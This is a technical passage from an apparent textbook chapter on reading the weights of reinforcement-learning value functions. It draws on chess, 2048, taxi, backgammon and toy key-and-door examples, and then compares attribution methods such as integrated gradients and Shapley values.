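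These numbers are still specific to the program and its search depth, and are not general values for the chess pieces. A knight was worth 2.72 pawns when the program searched four half-moves ahead and 1.75 pawns when it searched three. Most of that difference comes from the pawn's weight. Between search depths of two and three, the pawn's weight doubled from 0.39 to 0.78 while the knight's rose from 1.07 to 1.37, so the knight's value in pawns fell. Smith suggests that the values alternate between odd and even depths because fixed-depth searches favour one side or the other depending on who moves last. The learned values beat the textbook values at all six depths tested, with scores from 54% to 63%. They were good values for this evaluation function at the given depth, and a value estimate should be specific in this way because it describes a particular policy.

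The queen's weight also depends on the other features in the evaluation function. It fell from 11.49 to about 9.4 pawns when Smith added features for the squares pieces stood on. Smith had warned that the best material values might change when an evaluation included positional terms.

### From five weights to 309

The additional features gave each type of piece a weight for every square it can occupy, which brought the total to 309 weights: 64 each for knights, bishops, rooks and queens, 48 for pawns, which never stand on the first or last rank, and the original five. These features contain an exact redundancy. Every knight stands on exactly one square, so raising the knight weight by 1 and lowering all 64 knight-square weights by 1 would leave every estimate unchanged.

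The redundancy is visible in a smaller version with 27 weights, which described a pawn's position by its rank and any other piece's position by its distance from the centre. The weight for pawns in general was 0.83, and the positional weight for a pawn on its starting rank was −0.33. Only their total, 0.50, has a definite meaning, so the negative weight can't be read on its own as a penalty. Smith added the two weights together before interpreting them. On a scale where a pawn on its starting rank is worth 1, a pawn one step from promotion was worth 2.96, a knight at the edge of the board 2.86, and a knight in the centre 4.01.

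Few people could take in 309 numbers from a list. Beal and Smith (1999) displayed the weights as chessboards with squares in shades of grey, and found that the patterns matched advice in elementary chess books. Smith reports that pawns gain value as they advance, knights do best near the centre, and rooks do well on the seventh rank. He also reports that the queen has a high value on f7, a square next to the opposing king's usual position. The pictures help because they put the weights of neighbouring squares side by side, so a reader can look for patterns without studying each weight separately.

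Such patterns hold only on average. Smith points out that a rook does well on the seventh rank partly because the opponent's pawns tend to be there, with the king on the rank behind. The evaluation function has no feature for that relationship, so it would give the rook the same bonus after the pawns had gone. The weight therefore depends on the mix of positions in the training games.

Winning matches is weak evidence that weights mean what they seem to mean. In Smith's test, a program with random numbers in its square tables, redrawn for each game, scored 71% against one with zeros there. Search can benefit even from meaningless variation between positions. It is more informative that the learned weights scored 93% against the random ones and 74% against values a computer-chess expert had suggested.

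### KnightCap's thousands of weights

KnightCap had a much richer linear evaluation. Baxter and colleagues started it with ordinary piece values (4 pawns for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen) and set every other weight to zero. KnightCap then played people and computers on an internet chess server. In three days and 308 games, its rating rose from 1650, a solid amateur level, to 2150, which Baxter and colleagues compare to a human master.

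A later version had 5,872 weights, 1,468 for each of four stages of the game. Baxter and colleagues tried to keep them interpretable. Most features have descriptive names, such as DOUBLED_PAWN and CONNECTED_ROOKS, and the pawn's value stayed fixed so that every other weight could be read as a multiple of it. But the features overlap heavily. A rook on the seventh rank can affect the estimate through the rook's basic value, a weight for its square, weights for its mobility and a bonus for rooks on the seventh rank. None of these weights alone gives the value of having a rook there, and a low weight for the square might only mean that another feature already covers the benefit.

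This may partly explain Smith's complaint about the learned square weights for rooks printed in an earlier paper on KnightCap. Smith found little recognizable chess knowledge in them beyond a heavy penalty for rooks on their starting squares, which the KnightCap team had suggested encouraged castling. Smith's simpler program produced a rook table that a beginner could follow, but it had far fewer features that could share the credit.

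The starting weights also affected the result. When Baxter and colleagues started every weight at the value of a pawn, KnightCap's rating rose only from about 1250 to about 1550 in more than 1,000 games. Some features, such as a pawn that the opponent can't stop from promoting, are valuable but rare, so their weights can take a very long time to learn. A small weight on a rare feature may mean that the feature is unimportant, or that the program has had little chance to learn about it.

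KnightCap also used a modified TD rule. Its estimate could rise just because the opponent had blundered, and Baxter and colleagues did not want the program to count on blunders. They therefore set positive TD errors to zero unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move. This makes sense for a chess program, but the TD fixed point is no longer the target of training, and a reader can't tell this from the weights.

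### Linear functions with millions of weights

A linear function can become very large, as it does in some programs that play the puzzle game 2048. The player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four board, and two equal tiles that meet merge into one with twice the number. That new number is also the reward. Several of the best programs use *n-tuple networks*, which are linear functions despite the name. The designer picks a few groups of cells, and each group has a lookup table with one weight for every pattern of tiles that could appear there. The estimate is the sum of the weights for the patterns on the board. Each possible pattern is therefore a feature that equals 1 when the pattern is present and 0 otherwise.

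The tables grow quickly because every extra cell multiplies the number of patterns. Jaśkowski (2016), in *Mastering 2048 with Delayed Temporal Coherence Learning*, used four groups of six cells with 16 possible contents per cell, which gives 4 × 16⁶ = 67,108,864 weights. An earlier network had almost 23 million weights, which *Multi-Stage Temporal Difference Learning for 2048-like Games* (2016) breaks down into two tables for groups of four cells and two for groups of six, with 15 possible contents per cell. Jaśkowski also tried separate tables for 16 stages of the game, which brought the total to 1,073,741,824 weights.

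Later work needed fewer weights, but still hundreds of millions. *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (Guei, Chen and Wu, 2021) reports an average score of 625,377 with 268.4 million weights, compared with 609,104 for Jaśkowski's best program, which had 1,342.2 million.

A single estimate is still easy to check. Jaśkowski's program applies each of its four groups in eight rotations and reflections, so an estimate is the sum of 32 numbers. But reading the whole function at one weight per second would take more than two years for 67 million weights and 34 years for the billion. Individual weights also mean little on their own. One of Jaśkowski's illustrations has a weight of −2.01 for a row containing an empty cell, a 2, an 8 and another empty cell. A player can't tell from that weight whether the row is bad, because other groups include some of the same cells and their weights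 may offset it.

Jaśkowski deliberately added some of the overlap by including tables for smaller groups of cells inside the larger ones, a technique called redundant encoding. The smaller tables can't represent anything new, since the larger tables already distinguish every pattern in them. They can speed up learning, because the program meets a small pattern much more often than any large pattern that contains it. But they create the same ambiguity as the robot's two parcel counters, since a designer could move any amount from a small pattern's weight to the weights of all the larger patterns that contain it without changing the value estimate.

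Starting values also matter, because many patterns hardly ever occur. Guei and colleagues deliberately started their weights far too high. In their network of eight six-cell groups, an initial estimate of 320,000 gave every pattern a starting weight of 40,000. Visits to a position tend to lower the weights involved, so the program favours positions it has rarely tried. This improved its play, but a very high weight may belong either to an excellent pattern or to one the program has almost never encountered. Jaśkowski's multi-stage version similarly treated a weight of exactly zero as one it had never used, and copied the value from the previous stage.

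A 2048 program with fewer weights isn't necessarily easier to read. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) points out that deep neural networks for the game have fewer weights in total than n-tuple networks, but use all their weights for each output.

### Nineteen weights for a taxi

A function with very few weights can be misread too. Kim, Jang and Han (2025), in *VRAIL*, worked with Taxi, a standard test problem. A taxi on a five-by-five grid has to collect a passenger from one of four places and take them to a destination. A neural network first learns to estimate values, and VRAIL then fits a linear function with 19 weights to the network's estimates. It uses this function Φ to give the agent extra reward for moving to states that the function rates highly:

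R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The procedure alternates between the two stages 20 times. The linear version reached the target performance in all ten runs, compared with eight for the neural network alone. Kim and colleagues averaged each of the 19 weights over the ten runs, and the feature for having the passenger in the taxi had the highest average. They concluded that the model had identified this as a key subgoal.

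The paper doesn't spell out the 19 features, but the number and the labels fit a simple code with five features for the taxi's row, five for its column, five for the passenger (four waiting places and the taxi itself) and four for the destination. Exactly one feature in each group equals 1 and the rest are 0. If so, every feature has a clear meaning and the same units, and 19 weights are few enough to print on a page. But weights from different groups still can't be compared. Adding 10 to every row weight and subtracting 10 from every passenger weight would leave all the estimates unchanged, but it could easily make a row weight the highest of the 19.

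The training data do determine the differences between weights within a group. If the weight for a passenger in the taxi is 8 higher than the weight for a passenger waiting at some corner, then the linear function's value is 8 higher when the passenger is in the taxi, whatever the row, column and destination. Shifts between groups don't change this difference. The result of Kim and colleagues therefore supports the claim that having the passenger on board is better than having the passenger wait anywhere else. It doesn't show that the passenger's location matters more than the taxi's position or the destination. Comparing the range of the weights within each group could test that, since shifts don't affect the ranges.

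The size of a group can by itself create differences between weights. Suppose that every state is worth 12, so no feature matters, and that all the weights start at zero. Each ordinary gradient update adds the same amount to one weight in every group, so the groups' totals stay equal. By the time the estimates are right, every row, column and passenger weight is about 2.8 and every destination weight is about 3.5, so the destinations would top a ranking of the 19 weights. Their weights are larger because the destination group divides the same total among four features instead of five.

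The extra rewards also make it unclear whether the final weights describe values under the taxi's original rewards. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the rewards lowers the true value of each state by Φ(s), apart from effects at the end of an episode. A later fit could therefore describe what remains after subtracting the previous function, unless the procedure adds that function back first. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they added it back.

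Kim and colleagues also fitted a quadratic version, with a 19 × 19 grid of weights for pairs of features. This can represent facts that the linear version can't, such as the value of a particular square, which depends on its row and column together. However, the same ambiguity applies to blocks of the grid. They found stronger weights for pairs of columns and passenger locations than for pairs of columns and destinations, and took this as a sign that the agent prioritizes the pickup. But every state activates one combination from each block, so adding a constant to one block and subtracting it from the other changes no estimate. Another 72 of the 361 weights belong to pairs that can never occur together, such as two different rows, so the training data can't affect them.

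## Why the weights of a value network cannot be read the same way

A linear value function gives each feature one weight that applies in every state, so it cannot capture a feature whose effect on value depends on another feature. Suppose an agent earns 10 if it holds a key and stands at a door, and nothing otherwise. Let x₁ be 1 when it holds the key and x₂ be 1 when it is at the door. Each episode starts in one of the four states with equal probability and ends after one reward, so the true value of a state is its immediate reward, which is 10 when both features are 1 and 0 in the other three states.

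The best linear fit is

−2.5 + 5x₁ + 5x₂

| State | True value | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| No key, away from the door | 0 | −2.5 |
| Key, away from the door | 0 | 2.5 |
| No key, at the door | 0 | 2.5 |
| Key, at the door | 10 | 7.5 |

Every estimate is off by 2.5. Monte Carlo and TD learning both settle on these estimates, because the target doesn't include any later estimate. The key's weight of 5 is wrong both at the door and elsewhere, because it is the average of what the key is worth at the door (10) and elsewhere (0).

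Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature solves the problem. The function 10x₁x₂ is exact and linear in these features, with a weight of 10 on the product and 0 on everything else. The weights are readable, but the key's value depends on the product's weight as well as its own, which is 0. Picking up the key at the door also changes the product from 0 to 1, so x₁ can't rise there while the other features stay fixed. The key is therefore worth 10x₂.

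However, the designer has to think of including the product. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, warns that a linear learner cannot recover information that its features leave out. A designer could add the product of every pair of inputs, but an 84-by-84 image, a common input size for Atari games, has 7,056 pixels and almost 25 million pairs of them. A task that depends on a key, a door and a lamp together would require triples. Value networks learn their own combinations of inputs during training, so the designer does not have to specify them.

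### Two networks with the same estimates

Many value networks use *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output max(0, z). A network with one such unit solves the key-and-door problem:

20 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

So does a network with two:

10 max(0, x₁) − 20 max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

With the key and at the door, the first network outputs 20 × 0.5 = 10 and the second outputs 10 − 0 = 10. With the key but away from the door, the sum in the first network is negative, so it outputs 0, and the second outputs 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0. Without the key, both output 0.

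The two networks' weights suggest different explanations of these estimates. In the first, the key and the door have equal weights and count only in combination. In the second, the key adds 10 wherever the agent is, and another unit subtracts that 10 if the agent is not at the door, so the door only prevents a deduction. Someone who saw only the second network might conclude that the key is valuable in itself and that carrying it around is penalized. That reading follows the arithmetic correctly, but the task has no such penalty.

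Further training can't show which account is better, because both networks already have a TD error of zero in all four states and would not change. The same two networks also pose a problem for attributions, which are meant to divide the 10 between the key and the door.

The networks do differ on inputs the agent never encountered in training. If a new sensor reported x₂ = 0.5 when the agent was near the door with the key, the first network would output 0 and the second would output 10. The weights therefore contain information about how each network would respond to unfamiliar inputs, but you can't tell from them which network describes the task.

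This ambiguity comes from the hidden units. The key-and-door inputs are not redundant, so a linear function with a constant and these two features has only one set of weights for any set of estimates it can produce. The robot with two parcel counters had a similar ambiguity, but it came from a redundant feature, which a designer could find by checking the data.

### Reordering and rescaling

Some changes to a network's weights leave its output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these changes, called symmetries. The simplest is to reorder the hidden units, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. The phrase "the third hidden unit" therefore has no meaning outside one particular trained network.

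ReLU networks have a second symmetry. For any positive number c, max(0, cz) = c max(0, z), so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and its constant by c and divide its outgoing weight by c. These are all the same function:

20 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

max(0, 20x₁ + 20x₂ − 30)

2,000 max(0, 0.01x₁ + 0.01x₂ − 0.015)

The key's weight is 1, 20 or 0.01 depending on the scaling, so its size alone cannot show how much the key matters. Rescaling would change the network's output if the units used tanh, an S-shaped function, but reversing the signs of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights would not, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The sign of a single weight in such a network is therefore arbitrary too.

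*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! possible orderings and d independent scaling factors for a ReLU layer with d units. For a layer of 128 units, the number of orderings has 216 digits.

Two versions of a network that give the same estimates can still learn differently, because the scale of their weights affects how each update changes those estimates. Suppose the first two versions above both have a TD error of 1 with the key at the door. After one small gradient update with the same step size, the first version's estimate changes about 12 times as much as the second's, because its large outgoing weight makes the output more sensitive to changes in the incoming weights.

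These symmetries alone are manageable. A reader can rescale every unit so that its vector of incoming weights has length 1, much as chess programmers set the pawn to 1, and then compare units by their outgoing weights. The two key-and-door networks would still differ, because no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. Zhao and colleagues also describe weaker symmetries, which preserve a network's outputs only on some of its inputs, and a symmetry of this kind relates the two networks.

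### The last layer is linear

Most value networks end with a weighted sum. *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (2025) uses a typical design to test learning methods on five small Atari-like games. The network passes the screen through a layer of 16 image filters and then a layer of 128 ReLUs. Its estimate for each action is a weighted sum of those 128 outputs.

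Song, Parr and colleagues (2016) point out in *Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning* that such a network amounts to a feature builder followed by a linear value function. The last layer's weights therefore have the same properties as linear weights. At a TD fixed point, for instance, they correspond to an implicit model of the world, but this model predicts the outputs of hidden units instead of parcels and battery bars.

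We can name the hidden features in the key-and-door networks because there are only four states to check. The first network's single hidden unit outputs 0.5 when the agent has the key at the door and 0 otherwise, so it effectively computes half the missing product. In the second network, one unit outputs 1 when the agent has the key, and the other outputs 0.5 when the agent has the key but is not at the door. Once the features have names, the last-layer weights, 20 in the first network and 10 and −20 in the second, are as readable as those of a linear function.

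Nobody can check 128 units against every possible screen in this way, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a weight of 3 on an unnamed feature. Ordinary TD training doesn't require single units to have meanings that people can recognize, so researchers have to test whether they do. It also doesn't prevent several units from overlapping as much as KnightCap's rook features did. The features keep changing during training, so a last-layer weight that stays the same may multiply a different quantity a thousand updates later.

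Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, tried to make the last stage easier to inspect. They gave each action a fixed list of possible values and had the network learn a typical internal pattern, or "key", for each one. The estimate was a weighted average of the fixed values, with more weight on those whose keys resembled the current state. A second network turned the keys back into images. For Ms. Pac-Man, the images for moving right with an estimate of 25 showed yellow blobs in several places, which they interpreted as remembered positions of Pac-Man. They concluded that the learned features were extremely shallow and that the agent could easily overfit to the games it had seen. The arithmetic of the last stage was easy to follow, but most of their findings came from the images.

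Song and colleagues also give an example in which the agent's choices make the value function nonlinear. The state is a number x, which never changes. One action gives a reward of x and the other gives −x. For each action, the reward and the next state are linear functions of x. But a sensible agent picks the first action when x is positive and the second when it is negative, so its reward is |x| on every step, and the value is |x| / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this is 10|x|. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best linear fit is a constant 5 with a weight of 0 on x, which makes x look irrelevant even though it completely determines the value. Two ReLUs can represent the value exactly, as 10 max(0, x) + 10 max(0, −x).

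Song and colleagues studied features that are weighted sums of the raw inputs. They proved that if such features linearly predict the reward and the next raw inputs under the agent's policy, the linear value function has no Bellman error. This guarantee does not extend to features from a nonlinear network, because a prediction of the next raw inputs also gives a prediction of any weighted sum of them, but not of a nonlinear function of them.

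### Weights that hold locally

A ReLU network has another kind of readable weight. Each unit is either on and passes its sum through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network is one weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The input vectors that share a pattern of on and off units form a *linear region*. Within a region, each path from an input to the output contributes the product of its weights, or nothing if it passes through a unit that is off. The input's local weight is the sum of these contributions.

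Both units of the second network are on when the key is away from the door. The key's local weight is then 10 × 1 − 20 × 1 = −10, and the door's is −20 × −1 = 20. The table gives the local formulas for inputs between 0 and 1.

| State | Estimate | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key, away from the door | 0 | 0 | 10x₁ |
| Key, away from the door | 0 | 0 | 10 − 10x₁ + 20x₂ |
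| No key, at the door | 0 | 0 | 10x₁ |
| Key, at the door | 10 | −30 + 20x₁ + 20x₂ | 10x₁ |

These formulas are exact, and reordering or rescaling the units doesn't affect them, but they are poor guides to which features matter. When the agent has the key but is not at the door, moving to the door would raise the estimate by 10, yet the door's local weight is 0 in the first network and 20 in the second. Neither weight matches the increase because a unit in each network switches halfway between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. A local weight describes the effect of a small change in a feature, but x₂ can only be 0 or 1.

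Local weights are more useful for inputs that vary smoothly, such as a robot's joint angles, if the regions are large enough. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the formula changes. They trained agents on four simulated robots, using policy networks of 18 shapes with 32 to 192 hidden units. They drew straight lines between successive states of an episode and counted the region boundaries the lines crossed.

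The researchers had expected boundaries to gather around the states the agent visits most, since smaller regions would allow finer control. Along the path of a fully trained agent controlling HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the number of boundary crossings rose moderately during training, by about 50%. Long straight lines in random directions crossed roughly one boundary per hidden unit, so a network with 128 units would change its formula about 128 times along such a line. This number hardly changed with training.

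Cohan and colleagues repeated the HalfCheetah measurements on the value networks, again with 18 shapes, and found that the regions developed in much the same way. This is mildly encouraging for reading local weights, because training doesn't split the value function into vastly more regions where the agent spends its time. But the number of crossings doesn't measure how much the weights change at each one. Although the estimate is continuous across a boundary, its slopes can change abruptly. In the second key-and-door network, a single crossing takes the key's local weight from −10 to 10.

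Some value networks have no linear regions. The one in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* uses a smoothly curved function in place of the ReLU and rescales each layer's values according to their average and spread, so its local weights can change whenever the input changes slightly.

### Backgammon's version of the key and the door

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, showed how much better a value network could perform than a linear function. Backgammon players race their checkers around a track of 24 locations, called points. Two or more checkers on a point keep the opponent off it, but a lone checker can be hit and sent back. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) gives the 7 point as an example of a feature whose value depends on the others. Early in the game, holding it blocks the opponent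 and gives the player's other checkers a safe place to land. Once those other checkers have all come home, holding it is a liability. A linear function of the raw board has to give the 7 point the same value in both situations.

TD-Gammon used a network with one hidden layer, trained with TD(λ) on games against itself. In the first few thousand games, it learned concepts a linear function could also represent, such as "blots are bad" and "points are good". This was enough to play better than a typical human beginner. It later learned judgments that depend on context, like the one about the 7 point.

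Early in training, a network of this kind may be nearly linear, despite its hidden units. Each unit in TD-Gammon passed its weighted sum z through the same sigmoid function that Beal and Smith's chess program used. When z is near zero, the sigmoid is almost exactly the straight line 0.5 + z/4. At z = 0.1 the two differ by about 0.00002, but at z = 3 the sigmoid gives 0.95 and the line gives 1.25. If all the weights are small, the whole network is close to one weighted sum, and a reader can work out that sum's weights. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, used this to explain why a rival method, which made random changes to a network and kept the ones that won games, had produced weaker play. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, the weights were still very small when progress stopped, so the network was acting as a linear function.

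The same paper compares TD-trained networks with Pubeval, a program that uses two linear functions of the raw board, one for most of the game and one for the final race. In 10,000 games each against Pubeval, networks with 10, 20 and 40 hidden units won 50.7%, 55.7% and 60.2% of the time. Tesauro equates each percentage point with 35 rating points, so the 40-unit network's lead over an even score was worth about 360 rating points. That is close to the gap of about 400 between an average player and a world-class one. The 10-unit network barely beat Pubeval, so adding hidden units did not guarantee a large advantage.

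The 40-unit network learned from the raw board and played at a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. Later versions, which also used features Tesauro had designed by hand for an earlier program, surpassed every previous backgammon program. Version 2.1, which added a short search, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

Tesauro looked at the weights of the 40-unit network and found orderly patterns that resembled useful features. A backgammon player could recognize one hidden unit as roughly measuring the lead in the race. But experts learned from TD-Gammon's play rather than from its weights. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls by moving a single checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, where the opponent might hit it. When TD-Gammon played out the resulting positions thousands of times, moving one of the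 back checkers did better. Some players tried this in tournaments, and it soon became the standard choice. By contrast, a picture of Beal and Smith's chess weights showed the value of an advanced pawn without playing out any positions.

TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between many good and bad moves. It still chose good moves because the positions it compared were so similar that the errors in their estimates mostly cancelled. The difference between two estimates could therefore be more reliable than either estimate alone.

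### How large the gap is now

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* directly tests how using a linear value function affects a modern system's performance. Its agent, MR.Q, first learns 512 features of each state and action by predicting rewards and next states. It trains these features to have a roughly linear relationship with value, so they should suit a linear function well. A separate four-layer network then turns them into a value estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues replaced that network with a single weighted sum of the features and measured the average change in performance.

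| Tasks | Scale | Change with a linear value function |
|---|---|---|
| 5 simulated walking and running tasks | 1 = TD3, an established method | −1.17 |
| 28 control tasks, with body measurements as input | 1 = maximum reward | −0.58 |
| The same 28 tasks, with images as input | 1 = maximum reward | −0.41 |
| 57 Atari games | 1 = human performance | −1.35 |

On the walking and running tasks, the drop in performance is larger than the difference between random behaviour and TD3. The comparison may exaggerate the drop somewhat, because the rest of MR.Q's design suited the nonlinear version. A system built around a linear function from the start might lose less. The linear version would still not be readable, because its 512 features came from a neural network and have no names.

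*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that linear functions remain workable on small problems. It compares ways of exploring on four classic tasks, including one in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The methods perform similarly relative to one another whether they use neural networks or linear functions. Because the paper tests exploration methods, it doesn't directly measure the gap between networks and linear functions. The linear functions use tile coding, which lays several overlapping grids over the possible states and makes each cell a feature that is 1 when the state falls inside it. The car's state consists of a position and a speed, so 512 features can cover every combination, and anyone can plot the resulting estimates as a map. With ten measurements instead of two, a single grid with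 four divisions per measurement would need more than a million cells.

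## Dividing a value estimate among the input features

An attribution gives each input feature a share of one estimate. The features have names even when a network's hidden units don't, so an attribution can be easier to read than the weights. The key-and-door agent is a useful test because we already know why its estimate is 10 when it holds the key at the door: it needs both. These are the two networks from the previous section that produce it:

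one-unit network: 20 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

two-unit network: 10 max(0, x₁) − 20 max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)

### Four methods and one estimate

The simplest method uses the *gradient* for each feature, which in these networks is the local weight from the previous section. With the key at the door, the gradients for the key and the door are both 20 in the one-unit network, and 10 and 0 in the two-unit network. Gradients are rates of change, so they need not add up to 10.

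*Occlusion* replaces one feature with a neutral value and records how far the estimate falls. If the neutral value is 0, removing either the key or the door takes the estimate from 10 to 0. Each feature therefore gets 10 in both networks, and the total is 20, twice the estimate.

*Integrated gradients* starts from a chosen reference input, the baseline b, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x:

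share of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for feature i along the line

With a baseline of (0, 0), the line passes through (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2) and so on up to (1, 1). The one-unit network's hidden unit switches on when x₁ + x₂ passes 1.5, three quarters of the way along. Both gradients are 0 before that point and 20 after it, so each averages 5 and each feature gets 5. In the two-unit network, the unit that compares the key with the door never switches on, because x₁ and x₂ stay equal. The key's gradient is 10 all the way and the door's is 0, so the key gets 10 and the door gets 0.

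The shares from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the estimate and the baseline's estimate, a property called *completeness*. The two networks agree in every state the agent can be in, but they get different explanations because the line from the baseline to the input passes through impossible inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the one-unit network outputs 0 and the two-unit network outputs 5.

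*Shapley values* divide a joint result among the players of a game. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a vote needs a majority to pass. Any two parties can pass a vote together but none can alone, so each party's Shapley value is 1/3, despite the difference in seats.

For a value estimate, the players are the features. They become known one at a time, and a feature's Shapley value is the change in the estimate when it becomes known, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose an unknown feature counts as 0. In either order, the first of the key and the door to become known changes nothing, and the second adds 10. Each feature therefore gets 5. This holds for both networks, because the calculation uses only the estimates for the four real states, which are the same in both.

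With n features, the formula is

φᵢ = sum over sets C without i of [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where v(C) is the estimate when only the features in C are known and |C| is the number of features in C. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i.

| Function | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
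| One-unit network | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Two-unit network | 10, 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| 5x₁ + 5x₂ | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

The additive function in the last row also outputs 10 when the agent has the key and is at the door. But it outputs 5 when the agent has only the key, so it describes a task in which each feature is worth something alone. Its Shapley values are still 5 and 5, as are those of a function that outputs 10 whenever *either* feature is 1, so these values cannot show that the agent needs both the key and the door.

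This follows from the rules that define Shapley values. They are the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the estimate with every feature known and the estimate with none known.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- Nullity: a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Linearity: the shares for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of their separate shares.

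In all three tasks the two features are interchangeable and the total is 10, so any method that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must assign 5 to each. Occlusion distinguishes the tasks, assigning each feature 10 when the agent needs both, 5 when they add up and 0 when either is enough. However, it violates efficiency, because its values sum to 10 only when the features add up.

### What it means for a feature to be unknown

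When 0 stands for an unknown feature, integrated gradients and Shapley values can't attribute an estimate to a feature's absence, because an absent feature already equals its baseline value. Suppose the agent has the key, but its estimate is 0 because it is away from the door. With a baseline of (0, 0), both methods give both features 0 in both networks.

Shapley values can instead average the unknown features over the states the agent visits. If the four states are equally common, the average estimate is 2.5. When the agent has the key but is not at the door, the key gets +1.25 and the door gets −3.75, which together account for the drop from 2.5 to 0. When the agent has the key and is at the door, each feature gets 3.75 instead of 5.

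For a linear function, this averaging gives a simple formula:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

When feature i becomes known, its actual value replaces its average, and the estimate changes by its weight times the difference between the two values. The other features don't affect this change, so it is the same regardless of the order in which the features become known.

Partway through learning, the delivery robot had weights of 2 per battery bar and 6 per parcel. Over its three states it averages 2 bars and 4/3 parcels, so its average estimate is 12. After the first delivery it has 2 bars and 1 parcel, and its estimate is 10. The battery's share of the difference is 2 × (2 − 2) = 0 and the parcels' share is 6 × (1 − 4/3) = −2. In the weighted sum, the remaining parcel contributes +6. Both numbers are correct, but the +6 is relative to having no parcels and the −2 is relative to the robot's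 average load. The parcels' share is negative because the robot has fewer parcels than average, although each parcel raises the estimate.

This is the *marginal* treatment of unknown features. It fills them in from the robot's overall experience without regard to the known features, so it may combine three bars with one parcel, a state that never occurs. That doesn't matter for a linear function, but a network's output for an impossible state can be almost anything.

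The *conditional* treatment averages only over states that match the known features. Only one of the robot's states has two bars of battery, so knowing the battery level gives an estimate of 10. Two states have one parcel, with estimates of 10 and 8, so knowing the parcel count gives 9. The battery contributes 10 − 12 = −2 if it comes first and 10 − 9 = +1 if it comes second, an average of −0.5. The parcels get the other −1.5. The battery now has a share even though its level is exactly average, because knowing it helps predict the rest of the state.

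The two treatments differ most when features duplicate each other. The robot in the earlier example had two identical parcel counters, whose weights ended at 15.48 and −4.52. At the start of a shift, the marginal treatment gives the counters about +10.3 and −3.0, which reflects the function's arithmetic. The conditional treatment gives them equal shares whatever their weights are, because both counters carry the same information. It can even credit a feature that the function never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

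### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues based their framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), on the conditional treatment. They define a separate game for each of the three things they distinguish.

For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of an action, averaged over the visited states that match the known features. For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return if the agent uses only the known features whenever it is in the state being explained, and acts normally everywhere else. For predictions, v(C) is the average value estimate over the matching states. Beechey and colleagues prove that the averages for behaviour and predictions approximate the full policy and value function, respectively, with the lowest mean squared error of any function of the known features.

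In the paper's example, a self-driving car passes two road signs. The first shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the second shows a left arrow and 2 miles. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives 10, without discounting, so the returns from the two junctions are 8 and 9. Either turn works equally well at the first junction, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip.

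| What is explained | Right arrow, 10 miles: arrow / distance | Left arrow, 2 miles: arrow / distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | +0.25 / +0.25 | +0.25 / +0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 / 0 | +2.5 / +2.5 |
| Prediction (value estimate) | −0.25 / −0.25 | +0.25 / +0.25 |

With neither feature known, the car turns each way half the time. Either feature identifies the junction and raises the probability of the correct turn to 1, so the two features split the increase of 0.5. At the first junction, this doesn't change the return. At the second, turning at random would give an average return of 4 instead of 9, so the features split the increase of 5. The average prediction is 8.5, so the first sign lowers the prediction by 0.5 and the second raises it by 0.5.

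The distance gets half the credit for the steering even if the car only follows arrows. Beechey and colleagues show that if we instead assume a car picks a direction at random when it can't see the arrow, the arrow gets all the credit for the behaviour and all 5 points of the outcome at the second junction.

The same choice matters for value estimates. Two value functions for this car can give the same estimates at both junctions while using different features. One uses only the distance, as 9.25 − distance / 8, and the other outputs 8 for a right arrow and 9 for a left arrow. At the first junction, the marginal treatment assigns the whole −0.5 to the distance for the first function and to the arrow for the second. The conditional treatment assigns −0.25 to each feature for both functions, so it doesn't show which function's estimate would change if a sign had the wrong mileage.

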